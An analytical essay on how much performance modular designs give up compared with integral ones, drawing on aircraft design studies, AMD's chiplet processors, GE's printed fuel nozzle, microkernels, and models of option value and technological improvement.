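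Whitney sees these developments as confirming the argument, because chips began to behave like machines once they handled more power. That is fair, but they also show that absolute power, which he uses to distinguish products, is the wrong measure. A hot processor uses far less power than a car, but chips now use more power in a small area than they once did. The processor in Framework's desktop can run continuously at 120 watts, more than Whitney's rough estimates for an instant camera (30 watts) and a missile seeker head (50 watts), both of which he classes as power processors. A large machine with room for its heat to escape may be easier to divide into modules than a small device that uses much less power.

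### Suh's independence axiom

Some engineers draw nearly the opposite lesson from coupling and regard it as a defect that holds performance back. The best-known statement of this view is the independence axiom, which Suh (1996), in *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, presents as common to all good designs. Suh distinguishes functional requirements, which are what a product has to do, from design parameters, which are the physical variables designers can set. Under the axiom, designers should keep the functional requirements independent, so that they can satisfy each one without disturbing the others.

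With two functions F₁ and F₂ and two parameters P₁ and P₂, the relationship looks like this:

F₁ = aP₁ + bP₂

F₂ = cP₁ + dP₂

If b and c are both zero, each parameter controls one function, and Suh calls the design uncoupled. If only b is zero, the designer can set P₁ to get F₁ right and then use P₂ to correct F₂. Suh calls this a decoupled design and accepts it too. If neither is zero, correcting one function upsets the other. Suh rejects such coupled designs and thinks optimising them only produces "optimized bad designs".

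That seems too harsh if the only problem is finding the right settings. A designer who knows a, b, c and d can usually solve the two equations together, just as the architect who knows k can set the right targets for the two chips. Suh's better point is that an uncoupled design requires less information, because the designer doesn't need to know b and c.

In some coupled designs, though, no setting is good. Newcomen's steam engine, which Suh dates to 1705, let steam into a cylinder to push the piston out, then cooled the cylinder to condense the steam, creating a vacuum that pulled the piston back. Heating and cooling the cylinder in every cycle wasted steam and took time. In 1769 Watt moved the condensation into a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. Suh counts this change as turning a coupled design into an uncoupled one.

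Watt's engine is a good counterexample to Ulrich's claim that only an integral architecture can optimise global performance. Energy use is a global characteristic, and Watt improved it by moving one of the cylinder's two functions to a separate condenser. Newcomen's cylinder had to be hot for one function and cold for the other, whereas the motorcycle casing needs strong, stiff metal both to contain the engine and to support the motorcycle. Sharing a part between functions tends to improve performance when they need the same property and reduce it when they need opposite ones. The separate condenser presumably added mass, but mass hardly matters in a stationary mine engine.

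Suh replies that people who read the axiom as a demand for modular products confuse independent functions with separate parts. An aluminium drinks can has about 12 functions, including containing the pressure, surviving a fall, stacking and opening easily, but only three pieces: the body, the lid and the tab. The 12 design parameters are mostly geometric features, such as the wall thickness and the curves at the bottom. In one of his corollaries, Suh even tells designers to combine features in a single part if the functions can stay independent.

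The body of the can is integral by Ulrich's definition because it performs several functions, yet Suh approves of it. So a designer can accept Suh's axiom and still merge parts to save joints and material. *Part count and design of robust systems* (Frey, Palladino and colleagues, 2007) applies axiomatic design and two other theories to jet engines. Its case studies show complicated trade-offs when engineers try to reduce the number of parts.

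It doesn't settle whether the best designs have independent functions. For the can, Suh relies on the judgement of an engineer who had taken a course on axiomatic design. But a thicker wall would hold more pressure and better survive a fall while using more aluminium, and using little aluminium is one of the can's 12 functions. Whether a design counts as good also depends on which functions the designer lists. Suh considers an ordinary refrigerator door a good design if its only purpose is to give access to the food, but a poor one if it should also save energy, because cold air escapes whenever someone opens it.

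Global performance is the hardest case for Suh's independence axiom. Suh recommends treating cost as a constraint, because every design change affects it and so it can't be independent of the functions. A constraint only has to stay within a set limit, and the axiom doesn't require constraints to be independent. Mass and volume also depend on nearly every part, so the same reasoning would make them constraints. Treating mass this way works for a product that only has to be light enough. But a lighter aircraft can carry more or use less fuel however light it already is, and designers can't use the axiom to decide how much coupling to accept for each kilogram saved.

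## How large is the cost in machines, chips and software?

A designer deciding how much coupling to accept needs to know how much performance it adds. The best evidence would be a comparison of modular and integral versions of one product that do the same job, use the same technology and received equal design work. Companies almost never pay for both versions, so most published figures compare a real product with one that exists only on paper, or compare two paper designs. The figures also often come from people with a stake in the answer.

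### The blended wing body

In an ordinary airliner, the wings provide lift, the fuselage holds the passengers and the tail controls the pitch. A blended wing body merges the wings and fuselage into one wide, flat shape that does some of all three jobs, so Hölttä and colleagues use it as their example of a coupled design. The best-known account of what it could save is *Design of the Blended-Wing-Body Subsonic Transport* (2002) by Liebeck, one of the design's originators at Boeing.

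Liebeck starts with surface area because an aircraft with more exposed skin has more friction drag. For 800 passengers, a disc-shaped fuselage and a cylindrical one have nearly the same area, but the disc covers much more of the wing, leaving 7,000 square feet less skin exposed. The difference grows to 10,200 square feet when engines are added to both aircraft, and to 14,300, a third of the conventional aircraft's total, when control surfaces are added. It grows because the disc can serve as an engine inlet and a pitch control as well as a fuselage and a wing.

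The drawback is a heavier cabin. A round tube holds cabin pressure well because the pressure only stretches its skin, whereas the walls of a flat cabin have to resist bending. The designers first tried to fit round tubes inside the wing, but this led them back towards a conventional aircraft. They then considered giving each function its own skin, with a thin arched one inside to hold the pressure and another outside to carry the wing's loads. But if the inner skin ruptured, the outer one would have to hold the pressure as well. An outer skin strong enough to do that made the inner one unnecessary, so they chose a single thick shell.

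Merging the cabin and the wing also means that every decision about the cabin affects the wing. Passengers need a floor that tilts by less than about 3 degrees in cruise, which favours one curve for the rear of the wing section, but an aircraft without a tail needs a different curve to stay balanced.

Liebeck describes a comparison between a blended aircraft and a conventional one, both sized to carry 800 passengers over 7,000 nautical miles with the same composite materials and class of engine. The blended version weighed 15% less at take-off, needed three engines instead of four and burned 27% less fuel per seat-mile.

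People usually quote 32%, which comes from comparing a later design, the BWB-450, with the A380-700, a version of the A380 that Airbus never built, at about 480 passengers each. Liebeck took the Airbus data from a brochure. The BWB-450's structure was nearly all composite, while the A380-700's was aluminium apart from the outer wing panels. Liebeck estimates that the blended aircraft's outer wings would be 20% heavier in aluminium. The 27% figure is therefore the better estimate of the shape's own contribution.

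Even that estimate may be too high. The 800-seat blended aircraft had a wingspan of 280 feet, against 235 feet for the conventional design. Scholz (2026), in *New Blended Wing Body (BWB) Aircraft*, points out that a 19% wider span should by itself improve any aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio (the weight it can hold up per unit of drag) by about 19%. The ratio in Liebeck's comparison improved by 21%, from 19 to 23. By this reasoning, almost all of the improvement came from the longer wing that blending made room for.

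According to Liebeck's paper, the centre body covers the inner part of the wing, so enlarging the wing adds less drag than usual, and the best blended design has a wider span than a conventional aircraft. But airports limit the span to about 260 feet, which the early studies largely ignored. If both aircraft had to keep to the same span, the blended one would presumably lose some of its advantage.

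### Disagreement over weight

Later comparisons at equal technology are much less favourable. In *Hybrid Wing Body Configuration Scaling Study*, Nickol designed five pairs of aircraft for NASA, which calls the blended shape a hybrid wing body. The two aircraft in each pair, one blended and one conventional, had the same payload, range and advanced technology. The percentages below compare the blended aircraft with the conventional one.

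| Passengers | Empty weight | Lift-to-drag ratio | Fuel burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | +15% | +5% | +4.0% |
| 160 | +32% | +17% | +4.0% |
| 216 | +13% | +12% | −2.3% |
| 301 | +5% | +9% | −6.0% |
| 400 | +18% | +16% | −4.6% |

All five of Nickol's blended aircraft have a better lift-to-drag ratio than their conventional equivalents, but all five are heavier. Liebeck's 800-seater, by contrast, was 12% lighter when empty than its conventional equivalent. The two studies' fuel results therefore differ mostly because of weight, although Nickol's aircraft are also smaller.

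Small blended aircraft do badly because a short wing has to be very thick to leave standing room for passengers. In the two smallest designs, Nickol had to move the baggage from under the floor to either side of the cabin, and in the 98-seater the nose wheels have to swivel to lie flat. Range matters as well as size. The shape breaks even when the payload in tons multiplied by the range in thousands of nautical miles reaches about 86, which falls between a Boeing 737 and a 767.

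These results depend heavily on the estimates of drag and empty weight. If the blended aircraft had 10% more drag than Nickol estimated, none would save fuel, and if they had 10% less, all of them would. A 10% error in empty weight has a similar but smaller effect.

The choice of baseline can make the saving look much larger. Nickol and Haller (2016), in *Assessment of the Performance Potential of Advanced Subsonic Transport Concepts*, estimated that a large blended aircraft with advanced technology would burn 47% less fuel than a Boeing 777-200LR, and that a conventional aircraft with advanced technology would burn 41% less. The blended aircraft would therefore burn about 10% less than the advanced conventional aircraft it would compete with (0.53/0.59 = 0.90). Most of the 47% comes from the advanced technology rather than the blended shape.

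Supporters of the blended wing body think some studies compare it unfairly. In *Single-Aisle Airliner Disruption with a Single-Deck Blended-Wing-Body* (2018), Mark Page and colleagues discuss a study that found a saving of only 12%. They admire the study except for its centre body, which wrapped the landing gear in an extra deck, and they calculate that a properly sized body would raise the saving to 22%. If they are right, the study compared a less developed design with the tube-and-wing aircraft, which engineers have refined for decades. A new shape can lose such a comparison because of a mistake its designers would correct in the next version.

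Scholz is more sceptical. In his lecture, he accepts that the lift-to-drag ratio could be 10–15% better than today's aircraft and the weight perhaps 8% lower, but only if a single shell carries both the cabin pressure and the wing loads. With two shells, the aircraft would be heavier than a conventional one. In the summary of *New Blended Wing Body (BWB) Aircraft*, he rules out any "substantial" fuel reduction for passenger aircraft. That seems harsher than his own numbers justify. The fuel needed for a given distance is roughly proportional to weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, so improving the ratio by 10–15% would save about 9–13% of the fuel even at the same weight. Many airlines would call that substantial, because fuel is their biggest cost.

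### Blended aircraft in 2026

JetZero, which Page later co-founded, may settle part of the argument. Brock's *In Mojave Desert, startup JetZero builds novel plane* reported in July 2026 that the company was building a full-size demonstrator, partly with US Air Force money, and planned to fly it by the end of 2027. JetZero says the design could cut fuel use by up to half. Bjorn Fehrm, an aeronautical engineer and analyst whom Brock quotes, replies that the fuel savings from the shape are still unproven and that the shape suits military aircraft better.

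The demonstrator will have a pressurised cockpit but no pressurised cabin, and fuel tanks will fill the space where passengers would sit. Its flights can therefore test the drag predictions, but they can't show how much a flat pressurised cabin weighs. Comoglio (2026) reports in *JetZero Wins $5.3M FAA CLEEN IV Award for Jet1 Demonstrator* that the US Federal Aviation Administration is paying $5.3 million for instruments to record the airflow.

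JetZero has also replaced the original wingtip rudders in its design with V-shaped tails and winglets, Warwick reported in June in *JetZero Reveals Revised BWB Design As Demonstrator Takes Shape*. That looks like a small step back towards using separate parts for control. The company hopes to have a 250-seat airliner in service in the early 2030s, according to AVweb's *JetZero Adds $100 Million To Push All-Wing Demonstrator Toward Flight*. Scholz lists several problems it would have to solve first, including how to raise the nose at take-off, where to put the landing gear and how passengers would escape after a landing on water.

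An integral aircraft can still be flexible in some ways. Liebeck and colleagues found that they could widen theirs by adding a bay to the middle of the centre body, and keep the same outer wings and cockpit across a family of sizes. They had earlier written that any change to the wing area or cabin volume would mean a complete redesign. Liebeck also expected the aircraft to have about 30% fewer parts than a conventional one, mainly because it eliminates the highly loaded joints between wing, fuselage and tail.

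### Twenty pieces merged into one

Engineers can also merge parts on a much smaller scale. The fuel nozzles in a jet engine spray fuel into the combustion chamber, and GE's earlier nozzle tips were each made of 20 pieces welded together. For the LEAP engine, which GE developed with the French company Safran, the engineers wanted a more complicated tip. After failing eight times to cast it, they 3D-printed it as a single piece by fusing fine metal powder layer by layer. GE says the new tip weighs 25% less than its predecessor, is five times more durable and is 30% more cost-efficient.

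There is little reason to doubt the mass figure, which is easy to check by weighing the two tips. The durability figure is less certain. In December 2013, Gooch (2013) reported GE's claim that the nozzle was "as much as five times more durable", three months after testing of the first full engine began. No airline had yet used the engine, so the figure presumably came from laboratory tests or calculations. Later versions of the claim omitted "as much as".

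Neither figure isolates the effect of merging the parts, because GE changed the manufacturing process, the internal shape and the number of pieces at the same time. The printer might also have made improved parts for a welded version. But GE could hardly have got the new shape by welding the old pieces more carefully, so the effects of merging the parts and of the new process may be impossible to separate.

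GE also gave up very little modularity, because the old nozzle's 20 pieces were welded together and a mechanic couldn't replace one separately. The nozzle was already a single replaceable unit, and each engine still has 19 of them. The example shows that part count can be reduced with little loss of modularity, but it is a poor guide to what a designer would gain by merging parts that people want to keep separate. The weight saving for the whole engine is also much smaller than 25%, since nozzle tips are a tiny share of its mass.

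### Where splitting a chip pays

In 2017, AMD split the 32 cores of its first EPYC server processor among four chips in one package instead of putting them all on one large chip. At a conference that year, AMD compared this design with a single-chip version it had only mocked up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017*, the single chip would have had an area of 777 square millimetres, while the four chips together took 852. AMD claimed that the four-chip version nevertheless cost 41% less.

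The extra 10% of silicon directly measures the interface overhead. According to 3D InCites, it holds the circuits that carry data between the chips and some logic that each chip has to duplicate. The Next Platform adds that designers also have to deal with different voltages and timing and repeat testing and debugging across more pieces.

Splitting can still be cheaper because flaws land more or less at random on a silicon wafer, and one flaw can ruin a chip. In the simplest model, a chip of area A works with probability e^(−DA), where D is the average number of flaws per unit of area. A value of 0.11 flaws per square centimetre happens to reproduce AMD's figure:

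| | One large chip | Four small chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total area | 777 mm² | 852 mm² |
| Share of chips that work | 43% | 79% |
| Silicon used per working processor | 1,827 mm² | 1,077 mm² |

The four-chip processor uses 41% less silicon, counting the waste. This saving depends on testing each chip before putting it in the package, so that a bad one can be rejected by itself. If AMD could test only finished processors, all four chips would have to work, which would happen 0.79⁴ = 39% of the time. The split design would then waste more silicon than the large chip.

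The saving also depends on the factory's flaw rate. With fewer than about 0.016 flaws per square centimetre, the single chip would need less silicon per working processor. The model leaves out the cost of packaging and the fact that makers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. But it shows that AMD's 41% is plausible and is specific to one manufacturing process rather than true of chips in general.

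A single chip might not have been a realistic option. AMD's team concluded that it couldn't meet their goals for performance, memory and connections to other devices. In Tech Design Forum's *Scaling costs tip balance toward chiplets for AMD server processors*, AMD's Sam Naffziger says a single chip would have come close to the largest area that chip-making equipment can print in one exposure. Splitting the processor into several chips avoids this limit, because a package can hold more silicon than any one chip.

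None of these comparisons measures speed. Each link between two chips carries about 43 gigabytes a second, according to WikiChip Fuse's *ISSCC 2018*. If the four chips are divided into two pairs, four links join the pairs, so about 171 gigabytes a second can pass between the two halves of the processor. A single chip could have had many more wires across its middle, and shorter ones. A program that keeps its data near the core that uses it would lose little speed from the split, while one that constantly exchanges data between distant cores could lose a lot. AMD's comparison shows that modularity made the processor cheaper, but it doesn't rule out a loss of performance.

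It's also debatable how modular this processor was. Each chip had its own cores, memory connections and links to other devices, and could have worked alone as an eight-core processor, so AMD hadn't given each chip a separate function. In the next generation, AMD put the cores on chips made with the newest process and kept most of the external connections on an older process, because those circuits gain little from smaller transistors. A single chip would have forced every function to use the same process. Buyers can't replace individual chips in either version, because the chips are fixed inside the package.

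### Heat, distance and bandwidth

Whitney argues that signals can pass between modules with almost no penalty, which suggests that modular computers should lose little performance. AMD's processor fits this fairly well. But the argument assumes that signals can be weak and can take as long as they need to arrive cleanly. That assumption fails when designers need a great deal of data every second from a component several centimetres away.

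Framework sells computers that owners can repair and upgrade, but it soldered the memory in its 2025 desktop because a removable module would have been far slower. Suppose a module had cut memory speed by a quarter, from 256 gigabytes a second to 192. A program that runs a language model usually must reread much of the model for each new piece of text. If it reread all of a 64-gigabyte model each time, it could produce at most three pieces a second instead of four.

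In exchange, the owner can't add memory later, and a single faulty memory chip may mean replacing the main board. Framework accepted this only for the part where a connector would have reduced performance the most. The choice also depended on the product. In a computer that mainly displays documents, few people would notice memory that was a quarter slower, so removable memory would still be the better choice.

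Data centres face the same problem over longer distances. Their network switches send data through optical fibres, and modules that plug into the front of the switch usually convert the electrical signals into light. The signals have to cross the circuit board to reach these modules. They fade and blur along the way, especially at higher data rates, so the switch uses power to strengthen and clean them. Co-packaged optics puts the converters in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path and saves much of that power.

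The saving for the whole switch is smaller than the saving for the optics. If pluggable modules used 40% of the switch's power and the new design halved that, the switch would use 20% less. A technician can also replace a faulty pluggable module in moments, whereas a fault inside the package could put the whole switch out of use. Packing the optics close to a hot chip also couples the lasers to the chip's heat, which makes them work less well and fail sooner. Some designs therefore keep the lasers in a separate unit that plugs in at the front. These designs combine integral and modular architecture, like the motorcycle with an engine for a frame and an ordinary ignition. They place the other optics close to the chip to save power, but keep the lasers replaceable because they wear out.

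Weinstein argues that heat also pushes computers toward integral design. Laptops were limited both by how much heat they could remove at a reasonable cost and by how much power a battery could supply for long enough to be useful. Weinstein argues that engineers therefore had to design the processor, cooling and power supply together. The evidence is that Intel, which then had over 80% of the market for PC processors, was expanding into neighbouring parts of the computer.

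Intel's strategy is weaker evidence about performance than about business. A company with such a large share has other reasons to expand, such as protecting intellectual property, which Weinstein lists among the advantages of integral products. The strategy is consistent with a growing modularity penalty, but it doesn't show how large the penalty was.

Whitney is right that low power makes modules easier to join, but modularity still carries a performance penalty when a design has to move a lot of data quickly over a distance or remove a lot of heat from a small space. Modularity can also both help and hurt the same product. AMD's four chips were cheaper to make than one, but each link between them was a bottleneck for some programs.

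### Operating-system kernels

Modularity can reduce performance even in software, where it adds no mass or bolts. One example is the kernel, the central program of an operating system. In a monolithic kernel such as Linux, the file system, the network code and most of the programs that control devices share one area of protected memory and use ordinary function calls to reach each other. A microkernel keeps only a small core in protected memory and runs the other services as separate programs, each with its own memory, which send each other messages. A fault in one service is then much less likely to damage the rest, and the system may be able to restart that service without stopping the computer.

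Each message makes the processor leave one program and enter another, which takes longer than a function call. Suppose a message takes half a microsecond and each request needs two, one to ask and one to answer. A request that involves 20 microseconds of work then takes 5% longer than it would in a monolithic kernel, and a request with only 1 microsecond of work takes twice as long. But a program that spends a tenth of its time on those short requests slows down by only 10%, and one that mostly does calculations hardly slows down.

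A microkernel's result on a single benchmark therefore depends mainly on how often the benchmark crosses between services. In the same way, the loss for the two chips that share a laptop case depended on how strongly they interacted. Designers can use a similar remedy here, either moving the boundaries so that services that constantly call each other sit together, or passing data in fewer, larger messages. Both changes increase speed but give up some isolation or flexibility.

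Comparisons between finished systems also make it hard to isolate the effect of structure. Linux has had decades of tuning by thousands of programmers, so a microkernel might be slower because less work has gone into it. It might also be faster only because it supports fewer devices and features. The fairest test would run the same services on the same computer, once as separate programs and once merged. This is easier with software than with aircraft, because engineers can write the services as modules either way and decide only when building the system whether to keep them separate.

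### The comparisons side by side

None of the figures below comes from measuring two finished products that differ only in their architecture. The aircraft studies come closest to comparing designs with equal technology, but no one has yet flown a full-size blended-wing aircraft to check their results.

| Comparison | Result | Equal function and technology? | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended against conventional aircraft, 800 seats (Liebeck) | Blended burns 27% less fuel per seat-mile | Yes, but the blended aircraft has a wider span | Design study |
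| BWB-450 against A380-700, about 480 seats (Liebeck) | Blended burns 32% less fuel per seat | No, composite against mostly aluminium | Design study against a maker's brochure |
| Blended against conventional aircraft, 98 to 400 seats (Nickol) | From 4% more fuel to 6% less | Yes, but the blended aircraft have wider spans | Design study |
| Blended against conventional large airliner (Nickol and Haller) | Blended burns about 10% less fuel | Yes | Design study |
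| One-piece printed nozzle tip against 20 welded pieces (GE) | One piece is 25% lighter and five times more durable | Same function, but a new process and shape | Maker's claim |
| Four chips against one (Tom's Hardware) | Four chips use 10% more silicon but cost 41% less | Yes, but AMD never built the single chip | Maker's estimate |
| Removable against soldered memory (Framework and AMD) | Removable memory is far slower, with no figure given | Same processor | Maker's simulations |

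## Can modular designs catch up over time?

These comparisons describe each design at one moment, but engineers usually keep improving a product for years. A modular design that starts out heavier or slower can overtake an integral one if its designers improve it faster. How likely this is depends on how much a change to one part disturbs the others and on whether further work can remove the original disadvantage.

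### The option value of modules

Baldwin and Clark's book *Design Rules* (2000) uses the theory of financial options to value modularity. An option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to do something, such as buy a share at a fixed price. Similarly, designers who have developed a new version of a part can adopt it if it is better and keep the old one if it is worse.

Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, gives the example of a computer with four components. Each redesigned component is equally likely to be worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. Suppose two of the new components turn out better and two worse. If the components depend on each other so closely that the designers must take all of them or none, the new computer is worth no more than the old one. If the components are modules, the designers keep the two improvements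 and gain $40. The average gain across all 16 possible outcomes is $15 for the all-or-nothing computer and $40 for the modular one.

Under Baldwin and Clark's assumptions, redesigning a whole product changes its value by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Half the time the new design is worse, so the designers discard it and gain nothing. The average gain over all redesigns is therefore σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ.

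Now split the product into j equal modules whose changes are independent and have the same total variance, σ². Each module has a variance of σ²/j and therefore a standard deviation of σ/√j, so redesigning it gains 0.40σ/√j on average. For all j modules, the expected gain is

j × 0.40σ/√j = 0.40σ√j

Splitting the design has multiplied the expected gain by √j. Four modules double it, and 25 modules multiply it by five.

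If a modular product has four modules and starts 10 points behind its integral rival, and σ is 5 points, each round of redesign improves the modular product by about 4 points and the integral one by 2. The modular product therefore catches up after five rounds. Clayton Christensen's theory of when modular products displace integral ones addresses whether customers will wait that long.

Designers can also try several versions of a module and keep the best. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, apply this idea to designs that people can rank by quality only after making them. Each extra attempt adds less. If a design's quality has a standard deviation of σ, the expected gain is 0.40σ from one attempt, 0.68σ from the best of two and 0.89σ from the best of three.

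### What the option argument assumes

Rodrigues and Armada (2006), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, consider some of the assumptions behind Baldwin and Clark's model unrealistic. The assumptions they list are that module values are normally distributed and uncorrelated, that the variance of a module's value is proportional to the number of design tasks in it, and that splitting the design doesn't change the distribution of its total value.

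The gain from splitting a design depends heavily on the lack of correlation between modules. A change in what customers want, for example, can raise or lower the value of several new modules at once. If every pair of modules has a correlation of ρ and the total variance stays the same, splitting multiplies the gain by √(j/(1 + (j − 1)ρ)) instead of √j. With a correlation of 0.5, four modules multiply the gain by only 1.26, and adding more modules can never raise the multiplier above 1.41. With perfect correlation, the modules all improve or all get worse, so being able to choose among them adds no value. Rodrigues and Armada likewise find no reason to split a design into perfectly correlated modules of identical risk, unless the modules are cheaper or more valuable than the original.

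The assumption that splitting a design into modules leaves its total value unchanged rules out a modularity penalty. According to Rodrigues and Armada, Baldwin and Clark do expect the options to make up for some loss of value. The size of that loss has to be estimated from engineering studies like those of aircraft and chips. Rodrigues and Armada also warn against crediting modularity with too much, because a firm that can choose between an integral version and a modular one benefits partly from having two alternatives, as it would with any two designs.

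Splitting a design also costs money. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) includes the cost of working out the rules that let the modules fit together, which usually rises with the number of modules. If each additional module costs 4% of σ, the best number is 25, because further splitting costs more than it gains. Modules also differ in their value as options. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002), a module's value depends on its technical potential, the cost of experiments and how visible the module is to the rest of the system. A module that many others rely on is a poor candidate for frequent experiments, since replacing it may mean changing the others too.

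Finally, the formula only works if the gains add up. Baldwin contrasts computers with production lines, whose output can't exceed that of the slowest step. Speeding up any other step doesn't raise output, and random variation in the steps lowers the average. A processor whose speed depends on its slowest signal is more like a production line in this respect, even if its designers divided it into modules.

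Baldwin uses the option argument to explain why the computer industry changed so much. In 1980, the dominant companies made nearly everything in their own computers. By 2000, they had been overtaken, in the way the argument predicts, by companies that specialised in one layer, such as chips or operating systems, or that set the rules for combining the layers. But chips were also getting much cheaper, and Andy Grove of Intel thought this had helped cause the change, so we can't tell from this history how much modularity contributed by itself.

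### How coupling slows improvement

The option formula treats every round of redesign as equally promising, whereas improvements usually become harder to find as a product gets better. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model this process for a product with n components, each of which has a cost. In the simplest version, changing any component affects d components: itself and d − 1 others. The designers improve the product by trial and error:

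1. They pick a component at random.
2. They draw new random costs for it and the components it affects.
3. They keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

The same mathematics applies to any quantity that adds up across components, such as mass.

Suppose new costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. With d = 1, halving a component's cost also halves the chance that the next attempt will improve it. With d = 4, four random costs have to add up to less than the current total, and halving that total cuts the chance to a sixteenth. In general, the chance of success is proportional to c^d, where c is the current cost. A successful attempt lowers the cost by an amount proportional to c. The average reduction per attempt is therefore proportional to c × c^d:

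dc/dt = −K·c^(d+1)

Here t is the number of attempts and K is a constant. In the solution, c falls in proportion to t^(−1/d) after many attempts. The number of components affects K but not the exponent, so a product with many parts can improve as steeply as one with few, if each change affects the same small number of parts in both.

Suppose an integral design with d = 4 starts at a tenth of the modular design's cost. The modular design catches up when t^(−1/d) = 0.1 × t^(−1/4), where d is the modular design's value.

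| Components that change together in the modular design | Increase in total attempts needed to halve its cost | Attempts needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 22 |
| 2 | 4 times | 10,000 |
| 3 | 8 times | 1,000,000,000,000 |

A fully modular design overcomes a tenfold disadvantage quickly, but one that is only slightly less coupled than its rival practically never does. The exact numbers leave out the constants in the formula. With them included, a fully modular product with ten components catches up after roughly a thousand attempts rather than 22, which is still only about a hundred per component.

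The example also assumes that trial and error can remove the whole disadvantage, because McNerney and colleagues let costs fall towards zero in every design. Real joints, however, always add some weight. Suppose the joints add a fixed 0.05 to the fully modular design's cost, making it 0.05 + 1/t, while the integral design's cost remains 0.1 × t^(−1/4). The integral cost falls below 0.05 after 16 attempts, when the modular cost is still about 0.11. Since the modular cost always stays above 0.05, the modular design never catches up. Faster improvement can therefore overcome a disadvantage due to immature parts, but not necessarily one due to the joints between them.

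Most products contain some parts that designers can change alone and some that they can't. McNerney and colleagues find that the slowest part to improve determines the product's long-run rate of improvement. A part can improve whenever designers change it or another part that affects it, and each such change involves a group of parts. The part's rate of improvement depends on the smallest of these groups. The part whose smallest group is largest improves most slowly and eventually accounts for most of the product's cost. In the motorcycle without a frame, engineers may improve the ignition quickly, but changing the casing still affects the engine, transmission and structure, so making the ignition more modular would do little for the long-run rate. Progress comes in rare, large steps when a single part is the bottleneck and is steadier when several parts are equally slow.

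### Comparison with real technologies

Many technologies get cheaper roughly as this model predicts. McNerney and colleagues plot costs for coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors, and fit a power law to each. A typical technology's cost falls by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which matches the model with d = 3, since 2^(−1/3) is about 0.79.

This support is much weaker than it looks. The full exponent is 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and a cost curve can be used to estimate only the product γd. A technology with d = 3 and γ = 1 has the same exponent as one with d = 1 and γ = 3. Researchers also can't count the attempts directly, so they use cumulative production or spending instead. Some researchers think that performance depends exponentially on time, not on production.

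A real test would compare how coupled various technologies are with how fast they have improved. McNerney and colleagues propose calculating d from design structure matrices, but they don't carry out the comparison. They acknowledge that d would depend on the level of detail in the matrix, as measures of modularity do. Their model also keeps the pattern of connections fixed, although many improvements come from changing it. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes this model and its predecessors for omitting the exchange between science and technology. A new alloy or a better theory of airflow can make improvements easy to find again after years of slow progress.

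Software provides more direct evidence about coupling. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, by MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, found that tightly coupled components are harder to maintain and augment over time. This supports the idea that coupling slows change, but it doesn't show that modular designs catch up in speed or size.

### Too many modules and too few

The designers in McNerney and colleagues' model judge each change by its effect on every component it touches. Real teams often judge a change by its effect on their own module, which can make improvement much less reliable.

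*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) describes how this happened with Intel's Itanium processor. A team of as many as 500 people split into groups that worked on separate modules. When the designers first put the modules together in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically, and the modules kept growing as the groups refined them. Intel solved the size problem by adopting a new manufacturing process with smaller transistors. Engineers then began speeding up the slowest signals, which upset the timing in other modules. One revision could create work for several hundred people.

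To study this problem, Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated a design with 30 yes-or-no choices that fall into five true groups of six. Each choice's contribution to performance is a random number between 0 and 1 that depends mostly on the other choices in its group, with a few links between groups. Overall performance is the average of the 30 contributions.

The simulated designers don't know the true groups. They divide the choices into between 1 and 30 equal modules and give each module to a team. In every period, each team picks a random choice in its module and reverses it if that would improve the module's own performance. All the teams act at once and ignore the effects on other modules. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each version 100 times and averaged the results.

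With the correct five modules, performance levelled off at 0.680 by period 100, when the single-module design had reached 0.663. With 30 modules, performance stayed between 0.565 and 0.575 and hardly improved after period 10, because each team kept undoing the conditions that had made the others' choices good. Small errors in the number of modules made little difference, as the designs with three and six did about as well as the one with five. Large errors did much more harm when there were too many modules than when there were too few. The design with a fifth of the correct number scored 0.017 lower than the correct design, while the one with six times the correct number scored about 0.11 lower.

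The single-module design continued to improve slowly and reached 0.685 by period 1,000, slightly above the level at which the five-module design had stopped improving. In this simulation, the integral design was the one that started slowly and caught up. Its single team tested one change per period, while the five teams tested five in total.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also let ten simulated firms copy modules from each other. When copying was the only way to improve, having too few modules was worse than having too many, because a firm that copies a large module copies the bad choices in it along with the good ones. When the firms also made their own improvements, the five-module design did best, at 0.718. Designs with 15 or 30 modules barely improved, and the others reached between 0.69 and 0.71.

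From these results, Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who don't know the true structure should err towards integration. The simulation supports this advice for dividing up design work, but it doesn't measure the modularity penalty in the finished product, because it doesn't model joints or casings and every version searches the same set of possible designs. The results do show that drawing a boundary between two parts and ignoring their coupling doesn't make them independent. McNerney and colleagues' d therefore falls only if the coupling itself falls.

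Uncertainty can therefore count both for and against modularity. Arrieta, Fontana and Brusoni (2023), in *On the strategic use of product modularity for market entry*, modelled firms choosing a product while several technical standards compete. In their model, the better strategies are to enter early with a modular product that can support several standards, or later with an integral one. They tested the model's predictions on companies that entered the market for local computer networks in the 1990s. But they also cite several studies, including one by Fang and Kim (2018), on the limits of modularity when technological uncertainty is high. These ideas are compatible, because it is useful to keep a part replaceable when firms don't know which version of it will succeed, but hard to decide where to divide a product when they don't know how its parts interact.

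### Imitation

A company that improves its modular product quickly may not stay ahead for long. Pil and Cohen (2006) argue in *Modularity* that modular products are easier to copy because rivals can more easily see which part produces which result. For instance, Sony used a servo system to control tape speed directly in its cassette players, whereas earlier players relied on interactions between a motor, belt and flywheel. To match Sony's steady tape speed, a rival needed to understand only the servo. With a more integral product, a rival would have to experiment with combinations of parts, and might gain very little from copying most of them correctly.

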